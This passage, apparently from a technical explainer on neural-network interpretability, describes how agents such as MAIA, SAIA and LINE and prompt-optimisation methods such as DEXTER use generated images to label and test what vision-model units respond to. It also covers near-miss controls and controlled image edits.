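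A separate analysis tested whether the hypotheses preserve differences between neurons. For each pair of neurons, it measured the similarity between predicted responses to their most activating photographs, and between predicted responses to the images generated from their hypotheses. Across all pairs, the two similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. V1 neurons respond to stripes and edges of particular widths and angles, which are hard to specify in words and hard for Imagen to draw precisely.

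### Agents that run their own experiments

The monkey study ran a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent can decide what to test next. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example called MAIA. It gave the language model GPT-4V tools for finding the photographs that activate a unit most, generating and editing images, and measuring activations. MAIA wrote short programs that combined these tools. For instance, it compared a bowtie on a pet with one on a child, and added antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

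Rott Shaham and colleagues tested three descriptions of each unit, one from MAIA, one from an older labelling method and one from a human expert. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts that should activate the unit and seven neutral ones. The researchers pooled the 42 prompts for each unit, and another copy of the language model chose the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least.

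Pooling the prompts can expose an incomplete description. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, the prompts that fit the description least may include prompts for dogs written from another description, and the images they produce will activate the unit. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than the older method's and often about as well as the experts'. On artificial test units with known triggers, human judges preferred MAIA's description to the expert's in 53% of comparisons.

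MAIA still needed supervision because it sometimes favoured evidence for its first guess or drew conclusions from very few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, SAIA, intended to correct this. SAIA looks for attributes that a model relies on to recognise an object. After reaching a conclusion, it generates images of the object with and without the attribute. If the model's scores don't separate the two groups clearly enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. For a teddy bear detector, this process narrowed the proposed attribute from "educational settings" to interaction with a child.

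Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that they had modified to rely on a known attribute, such as a bird detector that scores birds higher on beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. They also built ten models that each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both together, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. The MAIA-style agent did not find both in any of the ten. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops searching after it finds one attribute. If so, it would probably also miss a second trigger of a polysemantic unit such as 4e:55.

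SAIA also found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that an object detector relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. It did less well on test models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responds more to men. The language model's prior associations may have limited which hypotheses it tried.

Several systems develop the same idea. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label sparse autoencoder features and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. In *UNBOX* (2026), language-model agents rewrite a prompt of at most 20 words, guided only by how strongly the resulting images activate a class.

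*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A small language model proposes a label, a text-to-image model draws five pictures of it, and the average activation is added to a scoreboard that the language model is given before its next proposal. The standard run has ten rounds, although in longer runs the labels improved until about the fifteenth. For one unit, the labels changed from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on Kopf and colleagues' test, while the best of three other methods averaged 0.84.

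The labels were much less accurate at predicting how units responded to ordinary photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a separate model estimate how closely each photograph fitted a unit's label, then compared these estimates with the unit's activations. The correlation averaged only about 0.05, though this was slightly higher than for the other methods. Errors in the separate model's estimates may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a label can name something that strongly activates a unit without helping much to predict the unit's response to most photographs.

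### Optimising the prompt

Two other systems use the unit's gradient to search for a prompt. In the notation x = g(θ), the text-to-image model is g and the prompt supplies the parameters θ. These methods therefore lie between direct optimisation and a test of a written hypothesis.

*Diffexplainer* (2024) adjusts the vectors that represent some of the words in a prompt. The researcher can keep the rest of the prompt fixed, for example as "the shape of", to find out which shapes activate a unit. But the optimised vectors don't have to match real words, so the method produces images without a readable description.

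*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It places a set of adjustable vectors in front of a sentence with blanks and gives both to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Changing the vectors changes the words that BERT chooses. Choosing a word is an abrupt step without a useful derivative, so DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word but passes back a gradient as if the choice had been gradual. The gradient from the unit was still too weak when it reached the vectors, so DEXTER adds a second objective, which rewards choosing the words that have activated the unit most on average so far.

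In a user study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and Diffexplainer with heat maps of what the units respond to in photographs. They favoured DEXTER for meaning and context, and Diffexplainer for shape, texture and colour. One would expect this if real words convey objects and scenes better than they convey exact visual detail.

A prompt chosen because it activates the unit isn't independent evidence about the unit. The same is true of LINE's label, because LINE searches without gradients but still keeps the highest-scoring label. Generating images from the final description with a different text-to-image model is a better test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used one model for the search and another for the AUC test, LINE's scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. So part of the original score came from using the same model twice, but this doesn't explain all of LINE's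 lead.

### Features that words fail to capture

Some features may have no adequate description. *DiG-IN* (2023) observes that text guidance is often too imprecise, so it optimises the image generator's inputs directly, including the starting noise. Zhou and colleagues argue similarly for EnergyDPS, calling text prompts an information bottleneck.

A search can also miss a suitable description that exists. LINE reached low activations for one unit that responds to graduation clothing. Its scoreboard starts with ImageNet class names, and none of these was related to the feature, so the failure came as much from the search as from the limits of language.

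A researcher can check whether the feature survives being put into words by captioning the photographs that most activate the unit and having the text-to-image model redraw them from the captions. If the unit responds to the photographs but not to the redrawn versions, the captions or the drawings have lost the feature, and a low activation for a written hypothesis is weak evidence against it. The monkey study included a similar check, but it measured how closely the redrawn pictures resembled the originals rather than how the neurons responded to them.

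### Near-miss descriptions

A description can also pass the test even if it is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a unit's activation is 20 for strawberries, 5 for other fruit and 1 for everything else. Nearly every picture of fruit would activate it more than nearly every control photograph, so "fruit" and "strawberries" would both have an AUC close to 1. If the unit instead responded equally to all fruit, "strawberries" would still have an AUC close to 1, because the images generated from that description wouldn't show other fruit.

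Unrelated photographs can't separate these cases. A better control is a near miss, a description that shares most properties with the hypothesis but differs in one that should matter. For example, LINE labelled a unit of ResNet50 "steam train", and Zaigrajew and colleagues showed that removing the train from a picture reduced the unit's activation to almost zero. But removing the train also removed its smoke, wheels and dark metal, so the label may be too specific. Near misses could test this:

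| Generated images | What a high activation would suggest |
|---|---|
| A diesel train | The unit responds to trains in general |
| A steam tractor in a field | The unit responds to steam engines, whether or not they run on rails |
| Smoke from a factory chimney | Smoke may be enough |
| An empty railway track through hills | The unit responds to scenery that often surrounds trains |

If steam trains activate the unit strongly and all four near misses leave it almost inactive, the label is much more credible. For a broader label such as "train", the researcher should draw many kinds of train and look at the lowest activations as well as the average.

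The empty track also controls for content that the text-to-image model adds beyond the prompt, such as the tracks under most of its trains. The researcher can place the train somewhere unlikely, such as a museum hall or a snowfield, to check whether the unit needs the usual surroundings.

Near misses are useful only if the pictures match their prompts. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their image tools sometimes failed on negative instructions, such as a request for a flagpole without a flag, so they told MAIA to name a replacement instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bowtie. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should also check the pictures before anyone measures the activations, and discard those that don't match their prompts. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to reject a picture only when they dislike the result.

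### Edits that change one property

Two pictures generated from different prompts usually differ in lighting, viewpoint and background as well as in the intended property. Editing an existing picture keeps most of these the same. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) measures the effect of an attribute s on a classifier with

f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s)),

where g adds the attribute to photograph xᵢ and C is the classifier's score for the edited photograph. The method starts with broad groups of attributes, such as features of the mouth, and then tests more specific ones, such as a beard. Because every attribute goes into the same N photographs, the scores show which attribute has the largest effect. To learn whether an attribute raises the score at all, the researcher also has to subtract the average score of the unedited photographs.

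Image editors can change more than the researcher asked for. In the removal tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the editor sometimes left the object in place or introduced visible flaws elsewhere, so they could not always tell whether an unexpected activation came from a wrong label or a bad edit. An irrelevant edit of about the same size helps to distinguish these causes. For the steam train, the researcher could have the editor replace a patch of hillside as large as the train. If the activation falls nearly as far as it did when the train was removed, the editing itself is probably responsible.
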